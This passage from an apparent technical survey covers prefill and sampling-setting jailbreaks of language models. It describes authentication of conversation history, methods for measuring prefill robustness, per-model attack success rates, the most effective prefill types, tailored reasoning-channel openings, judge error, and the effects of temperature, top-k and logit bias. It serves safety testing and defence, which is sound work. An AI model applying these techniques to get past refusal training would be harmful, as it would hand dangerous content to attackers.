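Here K is the key, s is the system prompt and other instructions, and the m's are the messages so far. The server sends the tag with each reply. When the customer sends the conversation back, the server recomputes the tag and compares the two. Suppose a user asks when a library opens, the model answers "Monday", and the customer changes the answer to "Tuesday" before sending the next question. The server's new tag won't match the old one, and the customer can't compute a correct tag without the key. The tag must cover the whole conversation, because separate tags for each message would let a customer delete or rearrange turns.

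Anthropic applies a check with this effect to its models' reasoning. Its interface returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer sends back with the next request so that the model can build on it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, each block is tied to everything before it (the system prompt, the available tools and every earlier message), to the model that produced it and, for some models, to the customer's account. If the earlier text has changed, the server returns an error, or drops the block if the customer has chosen that option. If the block comes from the wrong model or account, the server always drops it, and the model answers without it.

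The check's stated purpose is to prevent distillation, which here means training another model on Claude's outputs without permission. Anthropic's help article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, explains that a customer could edit the text before an encrypted block and get Claude to print the reasoning inside it. Anthropic began with accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where it sees the most abuse of this kind, and applies the check to them on Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, the check covers every account.

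The check leaves a large gap in the defence against planted turns, because it protects the text before a thinking block only if the customer sends that block back. Anthropic tells developers who need to remove secrets from a conversation to delete all the later thinking blocks as well. The interface then accepts the edited conversation, and Claude works without the deleted reasoning. The interface also accepts turns that another company's model wrote, provided they come at the end of the conversation so far. A customer can therefore still invent a history, but can't combine it with genuine reasoning from a different conversation.

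To exclude invented history, a service would have to require a valid tag on every assistant turn. Developers could then no longer write sample answers as assistant turns or import conversations from elsewhere. Even then, a valid tag would show only that the model wrote the text, so a harmful reply obtained with an ordinary jailbreak prompt would carry one too.

### What the limits cost

Removing prefilling broke software for users who had often never heard of it. In *HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that ordinary chat with Claude worked but creating a file failed. Based on the error log, the file feature appeared to end its requests with an assistant message. According to Agno, the change also caused silent failures, which are harder to trace than failures with an error message. Changes to the sampling settings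 drew similar complaints. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer objected to a same-day change with no transition period and asked how to get near-repeatable output without setting the temperature to zero.

Most uses of prefilling have a replacement. For developers who used prefills to get JSON, Anthropic recommends structured outputs, its name for constrained decoding with a schema. For classification, it recommends a fixed list of allowed labels. To skip an introduction, developers can ask for a direct answer in the system prompt and delete any introduction that still appears. To resume an interrupted reply, they can quote its last words in a new user message and ask the model to continue. But strict mode supports only part of the JSON Schema standard, and a request to Sonnet 5.5 can include at most 20 strict tools. A model asked to continue a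 reply might not resume at the exact word where it stopped.

Checks on the conversation's history affect a different group of developers, those whose agents run for hours. Many of these agents shorten their own history, insert reminders into earlier messages or change the set of tools, and any of these edits can invalidate later reasoning. Anthropic has added features that do the same jobs without rewriting earlier turns. Dropping the affected reasoning blocks also works, but it can make the model write many more tokens, so the company advises it only as a stopgap. Leaving the history unchanged also lets the server reuse earlier computation, which makes replies cheaper and faster.

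The harm to outside safety testers is harder to repair. Without prefills, they can hardly tell whether a model would recover from a harmful opening or continue it. Do recorded an attack success rate of 0% for three models, but the endpoints had rejected every request before it reached the models. The figure therefore doesn't show how the models would behave on a host that accepted the text. Auditors also lose a method that Cywiński and colleagues found effective for uncovering information a model conceals.

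A provider could reduce this drawback by keeping the field open to approved testers. Anthropic already does something similar with one model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it restricts to organisations it has verified. However, testers would then need the provider's permission, and they would need to know whether the version they tested matched the public one.

### Why open-weight models stay exposed

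All these rules depend on a server that the attacker doesn't control, so they do nothing once someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine. Authentication fails there too, because the server's software checks the tag, and the model itself will process a conversation without one.

A company that hosts an open-weight model for others should apply the chat template itself and refuse requests that end with an assistant message. With the common hosting programs, the administrator has to add the check for a final assistant message. The company should also close any endpoint that accepts raw text, because a customer could use it to write the template's markers directly. These steps matter most when the company has fine-tuned the model on its own confidential data and keeps the weights private, because attackers then have no copy to run elsewhere. If the weights are public, the only protection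 that comes with them is the model's training, which anyone with a copy can change.

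## Testing a model with prefilled replies

A prefill test measures how often a model goes back to refusing after someone has written the start of its answer. Developers need this figure before they publish a model's weights, and companies that host a model need it in case their limits on prefilling fail. The tester sends harmful requests with various prefills, sends the same requests equally often without them, and compares how many get a harmful answer in each case.

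### Choosing requests and prefills

The requests should be ones the model clearly ought to refuse, but published collections don't always meet this standard. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Without any attack, the models in that comparison had answered between 31% and 52% of them. Many of the requests were harmless, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have led a model to break OpenAI's policy. Counting answers to such requests as safety failures makes a model look less safe than it is.

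Two sound collections of requests can also give very different results. Struppek and colleagues used ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguous requests that mainly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and StrongREJECT, 313 requests on a wider range of topics. Without a prefill, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the ClearHarm requests at least once in 115 attempts, but to only 22% of the StrongREJECT requests. Prefills raised these figures to 99% and 90%, gains of 16 and 68 percentage points.

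The prefills should differ in type, wording and depth. Some types only express agreement, while others mention the topic of the request, claim authority or begin the requested content. Testing several wordings of each type shows whether a failure depends on one particular phrase. Before running the full set, the tester should prefill a harmless half-finished word to confirm that the endpoint continues supplied text.

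The judge, usually another language model, should see the request and the text the tested model added, but not the prefill. If the prefill contains an agreement to help and the model then refuses, a judge that reads both might count the agreement as the model's own and record a success. Struppek et al. and Brůna et al. both removed the prefill before judging. Struppek et al. also used a program to clean up the replies before judging, because some of their prefills led models to write garbled text, such as text with symbols between the words.

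### Two ways to count success

Struppek and colleagues tried 23 types of prefill, which they call strategies, with five variants of each. Every request therefore had 23 × 5 = 115 prefilled attempts. Let S(r, a, v) be 1 if variant v of strategy a gets a harmful answer to request r, and 0 otherwise. The two success rates over a set R of requests are

ASR_any = (1/|R|) Σᵣ maxₐ maxᵥ S(r, a, v)

ASR_best = maxₐ (1/|R|) Σᵣ maxᵥ S(r, a, v)

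The any-strategy rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 attempts worked, so it applies to an attacker who can try every strategy. The best-strategy rate is the success rate of the most effective strategy, with five attempts per request. Suppose strategy A works on the first two of four requests, strategy B works only on the third, and nothing works on the fourth. Then the any-strategy rate is 75% and the best-strategy rate is 50%.

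For the baseline, the researchers sent each request 115 times without a prefill, divided the replies into 23 groups of five, and treated each group as a strategy. This gives the baseline as many attempts as the prefilled test, and the same advantage of reporting the best group after seeing the results.

### Why the baseline needs equal attempts

If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K attempts is

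1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 2%, a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time, at least one of five attempts succeeds about 10% of the time, and at least one of 115 succeeds about 90% of the time. A tester who compared 115 prefilled attempts with one ordinary attempt would report a rise from 2% to 90%, even if the prefills had no effect.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in published work. One paper reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its method had 392 attempts per request and the rival had one. To test how often repetition alone would succeed, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests described above to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2, with no attack. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88%, also with about 50 attempts but with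 a different judge. Many of the requests were mild, which surely raised the success rate of plain repetition, but it would have raised the jailbreaks' rates too.

The formula applies to one request at a time, and an average success rate can hide large differences between requests. If each of 100 requests has a 2% chance of success per attempt, about 90 of them succeed within 115 attempts each. If two requests always succeed and the other 98 never do, the average is still 2%, but only those two succeed however often the tester tries.

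Without a prefill, Llama 3.1 405B answered 24% of the ClearHarm requests in its best group of five attempts. If all requests had been equally likely to succeed, at least one of 115 attempts would have worked for nearly all of them. Only 67% were answered, so the model refused some requests far more reliably than others. Testers should therefore record the number of successes for each request as well as the overall rate.

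### Results for 50 open-weight models

The study by Struppek and colleagues, published in February 2026, covers 50 open-weight models from six developers. Two judge models evaluated every reply. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard rated from 0 to 5 how much the reply would help someone do harm, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as success. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labelled each reply harmful or not. In the main results, an attempt succeeds only if the same reply gets a 4 or 5 and a harmful label.

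The table shows the results on ClearHarm for six large recent models.

| Model | No prefill, best group of 5 | No prefill, all 115 | Best prefill strategy | Any prefill strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528 update) | 54% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning left empty | 15% | 30% | 91% | 100% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 16% | 74% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8% | 9% | 92% | 100% |
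| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6% | 7% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1% | 1% | 32% | 75% |

How well a model refused requests under ordinary conditions poorly predicted how well it resisted prefills. Kimi-K2-Thinking refused almost everything in 115 ordinary attempts, but every request had at least one prefill that worked. Only Qwen3-Next Thinking kept much of its resistance, and prefills still got a harmful answer to three quarters of the requests. For models that already answered many requests, the any-strategy rate had little room to rise. Llama 3.1 8B's rate, for example, went from 93% to 98%. Its best-strategy rate rose from 67% to 93%, which shows more clearly how much easier the prefills made the attack.

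Larger models were generally no safer, since the any-strategy rate was about the same at every size within most families. Size can still matter without a prefill. In 115 ordinary attempts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model answered 93% of requests and the 405-billion-parameter version answered 67%. With prefills, the rates were 98% and 97%.

In one family, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, larger models did worse, with rates of 70% at 4 billion parameters, 78% at 30 billion and 84% at 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. But the two gpt-oss models also have this design, and their rates barely differed from each other.

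### Which types of prefill worked

The strategies differed greatly in strength. Averaged over the six models in the table, with five variants each, the success rates were as follows.

| Type of prefill | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitates a system-level instruction | 74% |
| Cites an invented scholarly source | 68% |
| Announces a set of steps | 67% |
| Agrees and names the topic of the request | 47% |
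| Agrees in general terms | 20% |

Prefills that disrupted the text, for example by reversing words or scattering symbols through them, also did badly. A tester who used only a general expression of agreement, the most obvious prefill, would miss most of the problem. The ranking also varied by model. For instance, switching to another language worked particularly well on gpt-oss and Kimi-K2-Thinking. A defender should therefore test several types of prefill on each model, not just the one that worked best elsewhere.

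None of the 23 strategies was designed for a particular model. When Struppek and colleagues wrote openings that resembled a model's own way of starting its reasoning, they succeeded much more often on the two models that had resisted. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the success rate rose from 32% for the best general strategy to 55%, and to 84% when they also ended the reasoning early. On gpt-oss-120b, all the general strategies together had succeeded on only 25% of requests when placed in the reasoning channel, while one tailored opening succeeded on 92%. They say they did little work to refine these openings, so a low success rate with general prefills doesn't show how well a model would resist someone who had studied it.

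### What prefills do to the quality of answers

A model that complies may still give a poor answer. To measure how prefilling affects a model's ability, Struppek and colleagues prefilled replies to harmless questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They compared each strategy's average accuracy with the model's accuracy without a prefill.

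For gpt-oss-120b, the prefills followed an empty reasoning channel, so the model answered without reasoning first. Its mathematics score, normally 96%, fell by between 10 and 54 points under almost every strategy. The three strategies most effective on harmful requests lowered it by 17, 38 and 34 points. Its science score, normally 70%, fell by 15 points on average. The opening tailored to gpt-oss left the model's reasoning in place and lowered its scores by only 5 points in mathematics and 4 in science. The two Qwen3-Next models' mathematics scores fell little unless the prefill disrupted the text, although some strategies lowered their science scores.

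Most of the drop in answer quality seems to come from skipping the reasoning rather than from the prefill itself. This offers only limited reassurance to defenders, because Struppek and colleagues point out that many harmful requests depend on knowing facts and need little reasoning. Most of the requests they tested were of this kind, and none were highly technical. They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, which would have required experts in sensitive fields.

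The researchers also compared prefilled models with copies whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. With no prefill and five attempts per request, the edited Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful answers to 78% of requests, the edited Qwen3-Next Instruct to 92% and the edited gpt-oss-120b to 98%. The any-strategy rates for prefills were about as high but took 115 attempts, so editing the weights was more reliable for the same number of attempts.

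GPT-5.2 then compared the best harmful answers from each method for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the prefilled answer better in 87% of cases for gpt-oss-120b, but the edited model's answer better in 86% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. A prefill test can therefore understate what someone could get from a model by editing it.

### Prefilling the reasoning channel

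An attacker can insert text in two parts of a reasoning model's output, the reasoning and the answer. To separate their effects, Brůna and colleagues combined three kinds of answer prefix (none, a fixed agreeable phrase, and a phrase that names the request) with either no injected reasoning or reasoning written to support a harmful answer. They tested three models, running each of the six combinations once on each of the same 100 requests from AdvBench. The table shows the share of requests that got a fully harmful answer.

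| Answer prefix | Injected reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | No | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Specific to the request | No | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| None | Yes | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | Yes | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Specific to the request | Yes | 97% | 76% | 0% |

Injected reasoning had no effect by itself, but it made both prefixes more effective on Gemini and DeepSeek. The largest gain was 46 points, for the fixed prefix on DeepSeek. A tester who had tested only injected reasoning would have concluded that all three models were safe from this kind of attack.

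Brůna and colleagues attribute the result to where the prefilled text ended. The injected reasoning ended with a complete sentence. Many tokens can follow a complete sentence, including the start of a refusal, which safety training has made likely. The answer prefix stopped mid-sentence, so most of the probability went to tokens that would finish the sentence.

The explanation fits the pattern in the table, but the researchers inferred it from success rates and didn't measure the probabilities. A more direct test would compare prefixes that have the same meaning, some ending mid-sentence and others at the end of a sentence. The explanation also leaves open why the reasoning helped so much once a prefix was present. Perhaps the reasoning made a refusal less likely later in the answer, where a short prefix has less influence.

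This experiment and that of Struppek and colleagues used different kinds of prefill and tested different models, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Struppek and colleagues placed most of their prefills for reasoning models in the reasoning channel and often succeeded. Those prefills opened the reasoning and left the model to continue it, and much of the harmful content appeared in the reasoning. Brůna and colleagues supplied a finished chain of reasoning, so the model had only the answer left to write.

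Brůna and colleagues expected models with an editable reasoning field to resist answer prefixes better, because the reasoning might lead the model back to refusing. DeepSeek, which has such a field, did resist better than Gemini. Two models are too few to support the general claim, especially since they also differ in their training and Gemini's interface leaves its safety filter off by default.

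Claude Haiku 4.5 shows that a model can continue supplied text and still refuse harmful requests. Anthropic lists susceptibility to prefills among the things it evaluates. The experiment doesn't show which part of the model's training led it to refuse. It also can't rule out a small weakness, because one harmful answer in 100 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%.

Readers can't compare Haiku's 1% with the any-strategy rates for open-weight models, because Haiku's test allowed one attempt per request and theirs allowed 115. If every request had a 1% chance per attempt, 115 independent attempts would succeed at least once on 69% of requests. If attempts succeed on only one unusual request, the rate would stay near 1%. A single attempt per request can't distinguish these cases.

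### Harmful reasoning and partial answers

In Struppek's tests, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models often wrote harmful content in the reasoning channel and then refused in the answer. The researchers counted these replies as successful attacks. Someone running an open-weight model can read all of the reasoning, and the researchers found that the harmful parts of it were usually well organised, often as numbered steps or working code.

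A tester who checks only the final answer would count the same replies as refusals. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) tested models that reasoned before answering, but gave the judges only the answers. Judging only the answer is reasonable for a service that hides the reasoning from its users. A report can give separate rates for harmful content anywhere in the output and for harmful content in the answer.

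Partial answers raise a similar problem. Brůna and colleagues put replies in a separate category if the model wrote more than one sentence of harmful content before stopping itself. With the fixed prefix and no injected reasoning, DeepSeek gave a full harmful answer to 19% of requests and a partial one to another 22%. Its failure rate is therefore 19%, or 41% if partial answers count as failures. When the fixed prefix followed injected reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave full answers to only 1% of requests but partial answers to 8%.

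Partial answers are also useful for training and monitoring. DeepSeek's 22% came from replies in which the model started to comply and then recovered, whereas a model that refuses at once never writes the harmful sentences. A test that records only success or failure doesn't distinguish between the two, because both end safely.

### How much the judge matters

Two judges can give very different rates for the same replies. The table shows some of Struppek's ClearHarm results for each judge alone and for both together.

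| Model and test | gpt-oss-safeguard alone | Qwen3Guard alone | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, best prefill strategy | 88% | 97% | 32% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, any prefill strategy | 96% | 100% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b, any prefill in the reasoning channel | 40% | 84% | 25% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct, 115 attempts without a prefill | 11% | 70% | 7% |

For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best strategy's success rate would be about 90% if measured by either judge alone. But the judges often flagged different replies, and with any one strategy, both flagged the same reply for at most 32% of requests. The model's apparent strength in the main results therefore depends heavily on requiring both judges to flag a reply.

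In the last row, Qwen3Guard's figure was 70% with both five and 115 attempts. Random mistakes would have raised the figure as the attempts increased, so the judges must have disagreed consistently about the replies to certain requests. *ShallowDefend* compared several judges on the same replies and also found that their verdicts were only moderately correlated.

Bin Safi studied the problem directly by giving eight language models 900 replies to judge. A Qwen model had written the replies under ordinary jailbreak prompts, not prefills. Each judge labelled each reply "refuse", "evasive", "comply" or "gibberish". The share marked "comply" ranged from 1.0% for Llama 3.1 8B to 24.8% for gpt-oss-20b. The share not marked as refusals varied less, from 38% to 61%.

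The judges with the lowest figures had mostly put compliant replies in the "evasive" category. They did this especially often when a reply presented harmful content as fiction or history, because the instructions listed fiction as a sign of evasion. Some prefills frame the answer similarly and could cause the same mistake. On a second set of 900 replies, Llama 3.1 8B marked none as compliant, while Claude Opus 5 marked 20%. Llama still agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the replies, because most were obvious refusals.

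A judge can therefore have a high overall agreement rate and never detect a successful attack. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many replies each judge put in each category. If a judge labels 180 replies evasive and none compliant, someone should read the evasive ones. The weak judges were all general-purpose models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and had to answer with a single word. Struppek's two judges were the safety-tuned gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard, a dedicated safety classifier. Bin Safi didn't find this weakness in gpt-oss-safeguard and didn't test dedicated safety classifiers.

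### False alarms over many attempts

A judge can also flag harmless replies, and this matters more as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals, and its errors are independent, a model that refuses all 115 attempts at every request will still seem to fail on 69% of requests, because at least one of its replies will be flagged.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that false alarms are common in practice. The researchers ran five kinds of attack, none of them prefills, on four open-weight models. People rated 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with it on only 1,437. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges did little better than chance. The selection left out all the obvious refusals that the first judge had correctly passed, so the four judges would score much better on a full set of replies,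 but the flagged replies determine an attack success rate.

The researchers suggest multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people confirm as harmful. In one comparison, an attack that makes thousands of slightly altered attempts had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. They also recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. Combining judges helped less than one might expect, because for some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

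Struppek's baseline offers a partial check on this problem. In 115 ordinary attempts at each of 179 requests, the two judges together flagged Qwen3-Next Thinking on only one request, so they must rarely mistake that model's plain refusals for harmful answers. The check doesn't cover replies that begin mid-sentence or mix harmful text with a refusal, which are common after a prefill.

### Checking the judge against people

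Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but ignores harmful replies that the judge missed. Chouldechova and colleagues give the full relationship for tests with one reply per request. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies it flags. Suppose two models both give harmful replies half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. For the first model, the judge flags 76% of harmful replies and 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful replies is 46%. For the second, it flags 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies.

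If the tester knows both error rates, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the second model, this is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. To estimate the error rates, people have to label some replies that the judge flagged and some that it passed. They should do this separately for each model and each type of prefill, since both can change the kind of text the judge reads. The formula doesn't correct an any-strategy rate, where one mistake among 115 replies can change the result for a request.

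Neither prefill study did a check this thorough. Struppek and colleagues read some of the replies themselves and reported a few errors in both directions, which didn't seem to affect the overall trends. In Brůna's study, one researcher rescored 100 replies and agreed exactly with the automatic judge on 92. All 100 came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was also the judge, under one combination of prefix and reasoning, so the check provides little evidence of the judge's accuracy on Claude's partial answers or Gemini's replies.

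People aren't a perfect standard either. Two people independently labelled two samples of Bin Safi's replies, about 40 in each, and agreed on 85% of one sample and 79% of the other. Having two people label the same replies shows how much of the disagreement with a judge comes from unclear cases. Written rules also help, for instance on whether a harmful answer with wrong details counts.

### Short and long prefills

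Most of the prefills in both studies were only a sentence or two long. Struppek and colleagues leave the effect of length to later work, and Brůna and colleagues didn't vary it separately. Their results therefore don't show how a model behaves after several paragraphs of a harmful answer. Qi's experiment with Llama 2 used prefills of at most forty tokens, and a model trained to recover from short prefills might still fail after long ones. Some tests of defences that act during generation use prefills of hundreds of tokens.

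To measure the effect of depth, a tester can take one prepared harmful answer per request and cut it off at several points, for example after 5, 20, 100 and 500 tokens. Using the same answer throughout keeps the style and content from changing along with the length. If Brůna's explanation is right, it also matters whether a cut falls within a sentence or at the end of one, so the test should include both at each depth. The judge should still read only the new text, because the test measures whether the model adds harmful content, and a 500-token prefill may already contain most of it.

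## Testing a model under different sampling settings

Even without a prefill, sampling settings affect how often a model begins a harmful answer. If a company tests its model at one temperature and lets customers choose another, the test doesn't measure how often the model will refuse when customers use it.

### How the settings change the odds

The model gives each token v a logit z(v). At temperature T, the software converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

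P(v) = exp( z(v) / T ) / Σᵤ exp( z(u) / T )

The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Dividing one token's probability by another's leaves only the gap between their logits:

P(a) / P(b) = exp( [z(a) − z(b)] / T )

Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every gap between the tokens' scores. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 100%. Software handles a temperature of zero by always taking that token, which is called greedy decoding.

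Suppose only two tokens can open a reply, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer, and the refusal token's logit is 6 higher. The compliant token's probability is 1/(1 + e⁶), or 0.25%, at a temperature of 1, and 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%, at a temperature of 2. The table also gives the chance that it appears at least once in 50 independent draws.

| Setting | One draw | At least once in 50 draws |
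|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.0006% | 0.03% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.25% | 12% |
| Temperature 2 | 4.7% | 91% |
| Temperature 1 or 2, top-p 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-k 2 | 0.25% | 12% |
| Temperature 2, top-k 2 | 4.7% | 91% |

A top-p of 0.9 removes the compliant token at both temperatures because the refusing token alone has more than 90% of the probability. If the software applies the temperature first, top-p stops removing the compliant token at a temperature of about 2.7, where the refusing token's probability falls below 90%. A top-k of 2 keeps the two most likely tokens, however unlikely the second one is.

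Real replies are more complicated because many tokens can open a refusal, the software samples again at every step, and a compliant first word doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. High temperatures also produce nonsense. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 2 with its default top-p, and a detector flagged 99.97% of the replies as degenerate text.

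The rate of harmful answers can fall as the temperature rises, even while refusals become less reliable. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, five times at each of four temperatures. At the highest temperature, 1.0, the models complied least often (3.0% of the time), but their decisions on individual requests were also least consistent. Larsen suggests that some of these replies were too incoherent to count as compliance.

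### The first attacks on sampling settings

Huang, Gupta and colleagues showed in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023) that changing temperature, top-k and top-p was enough to get harmful answers from aligned open-weight models. The attacker doesn't need to rewrite the request or train anything.

Qi and colleagues later ran this attack on Llama 2 7B Chat. It succeeded on 55% of their own harmful requests and on 84% of those Huang's group had used. The retraining that had made the model resist prefills cut these rates to 11% and 1%, which supports their view that the attack exploits shallow alignment.

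Huang and colleagues suggested another cause, that developers align their models under default settings and leave other settings less protected. To test that idea, a researcher needs to know which replies each setting makes possible, but random samples mostly show the common ones.

### Searching for a harmful reply

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, built a program that searches for rare replies. It tries to solve what they call the jailbreak oracle problem: for a given model, request and settings, is there a harmful reply r whose probability exceeds a threshold? For a reply of n tokens, the condition is

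P(r | x) ≥ ε · Lₙ

Lₙ is the average probability of the first n tokens of an ordinary reply under the same settings. It adjusts for length, because any particular text becomes less probable as it gets longer. The main tests used ε = 10⁻⁴.

Lin and colleagues describe this as covering harmful replies that might appear once in 10,000 generations, but that description is loose. If an ordinary 20-token opening has a probability of one in a million, the threshold is 10,000 times lower, or one in ten billion. The overall chance of a harmful reply could be much higher than that, since many different wordings may be harmful. The search shows that a harmful reply is possible but doesn't measure how often one occurs.

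The program first samples ten ordinary replies. If none is harmful, it searches a tree in which each branch adds one token that the settings permit. It writes several trial continuations of each branch, a judge model scores them, and the program explores the branch with the best average score first. For the first 20 tokens of a reply, the program picks among the permitted tokens with equal probability when writing tr
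ial continuations, because the model's own probabilities would usually lead back to a refusal. The search ends when the program finds a harmful reply, when no branches above the threshold remain, or after ten minutes.

The table shows the share of 128 requests for which the program found a harmful reply under each model's default settings. The middle column gives the result of random sampling that processed the same number of tokens.

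| Model | Random sampling | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 7% |

The search helped most on models that seldom gave harmful answers. But it often timed out, including on 70% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B, and a timeout doesn't show whether the model is safe. For Llama 3.1 8B, the search ruled out harmful replies above the threshold on only about 6% of requests.

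### Why the search found top-k riskier

With top-k sampling, the search found a harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B for more than 90% of the requests, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. With the default top-p of 0.9, it found one for 24% of them. When a model strongly favours refusing, top-p may leave only tokens that lead to a refusal, whereas top-k always leaves k candidates. The search had an average of 2.3 permitted tokens per step under the default settings, and five at every step with k = 5.

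For 30 of the 128 requests, the search found nothing under the default settings but succeeded when the researchers changed them. Lin and colleagues see this as support for Huang's idea that training fits the default settings too closely. A simpler explanation may be that looser settings permit more replies from any model. Some of the 30 may also have been timeouts. The threshold also varies, because a setting that spreads probability more widely makes ordinary replies less probable and so lowers Lₙ.

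The search could also produce false alarms, because the program evaluated about 9,700 sequences per request and Lin and colleagues chose the judge model with the highest discovery rate of five set-ups, which could favour a lenient one. But the search found no harmful replies from a model with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training so that it learns to stay safe. With top-k of 5, it found them for only 2.3% of requests. The judge must therefore rarely mistake plain refusals for harmful answers, though it might still misjudge replies that mix the two.

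Top-k appears to have a milder effect under ordinary sampling. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested models trained to make a safety decision before they reason. Looser values of all three settings generally raised the attack success rate, but temperature mattered most, with a sharp rise above 0.8 on one of the two sets of requests. The worked example may explain how this fits with Lin's result. With a top-k of 2, the compliant token is still available at a probability of 0.25%, so random draws rarely select it, but a search can look for it.

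### When temperature hardly matters

In October 2025, Chen, Han and colleagues reported in *Strong but Brittle* that temperature made little difference to their attacks on reasoning models. Success rates stayed high at every temperature from 0 to 1.6. Their main results used greedy decoding, so the most likely reply to most requests was already harmful.

Whether temperature matters depends on which token is most probable before sampling. The table extends the worked example to cases where refusal has a small lead and where compliance has a large one.

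| Leading token | Greedy | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, by 6 logits | 0% | 0.25% | 4.7% |
| Refusal, by 2 logits | 0% | 12% | 27% |
| Compliance, by 6 logits | 100% | 99.75% | 95% |

*The entries give the chance of drawing the compliant token.*

Huang's attack works on requests like those in the first two rows, while Chen's attacks produce the third, where raising the temperature adds little. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-32B, with a success rate of 87.4% under greedy decoding and only 90.1% at a temperature of 1.

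The middle row describes attacks that weaken a refusal without reversing it. When Lin and colleagues tested requests that an automated attack had rewritten for Qwen 3, greedy decoding gave harmful answers to 13% of them, while the search found harmful replies for 47%. A test that uses only greedy decoding would miss the replies that only the search found and count those attacks as failed.

### Logit bias and combined models

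Unlike temperature, logit bias can change which token leads. If the software adds a bias b(v) to each token's logit before applying the temperature, the probabilities become

P(v) ∝ exp( [z(v) + b(v)] / T )

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". In the example, adding a bias of +6 to the compliant token makes it as likely as the refusal token at every temperature. With a larger bias, the compliant token becomes the most likely, so greedy decoding selects it and a low top-p can exclude the refusal. Lowering the temperature then makes the harmful opening more likely, although it makes refusal more likely when the refusal token ranks first. Constrained decoding forbids tokens, which is equivalent to giving them a bias of negative infinity.

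Software can also combine the logits of two models that share a vocabulary. One simple rule is

z(v) = (1 − w) · z₁(v) + w · z₂(v)

The weight w sets the second model's influence. Suppose the refusal token's logit is 6 higher than the compliant token's in the first model and 2 lower in the second, and w is 0.5. The refusal token's combined lead is then 2 logits, and the compliant token's probability rises from 0.25% to 12%. If the refusal token's logit is instead 10 higher in the second model, the combined lead is 8 and the compliant token's probability falls from 0.25% to 0.03%.

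Howard and colleagues cite both attacks that change the next-token probabilities of aligned models without changing their weights, and a defence called SafeDecoding that shifts the first few tokens towards those favoured by a model with extra safety training. The attacker has to intervene at every decoding step, so these attacks don't work on a hosted service that returns only finished text.

### Checking for a refusal before sampling

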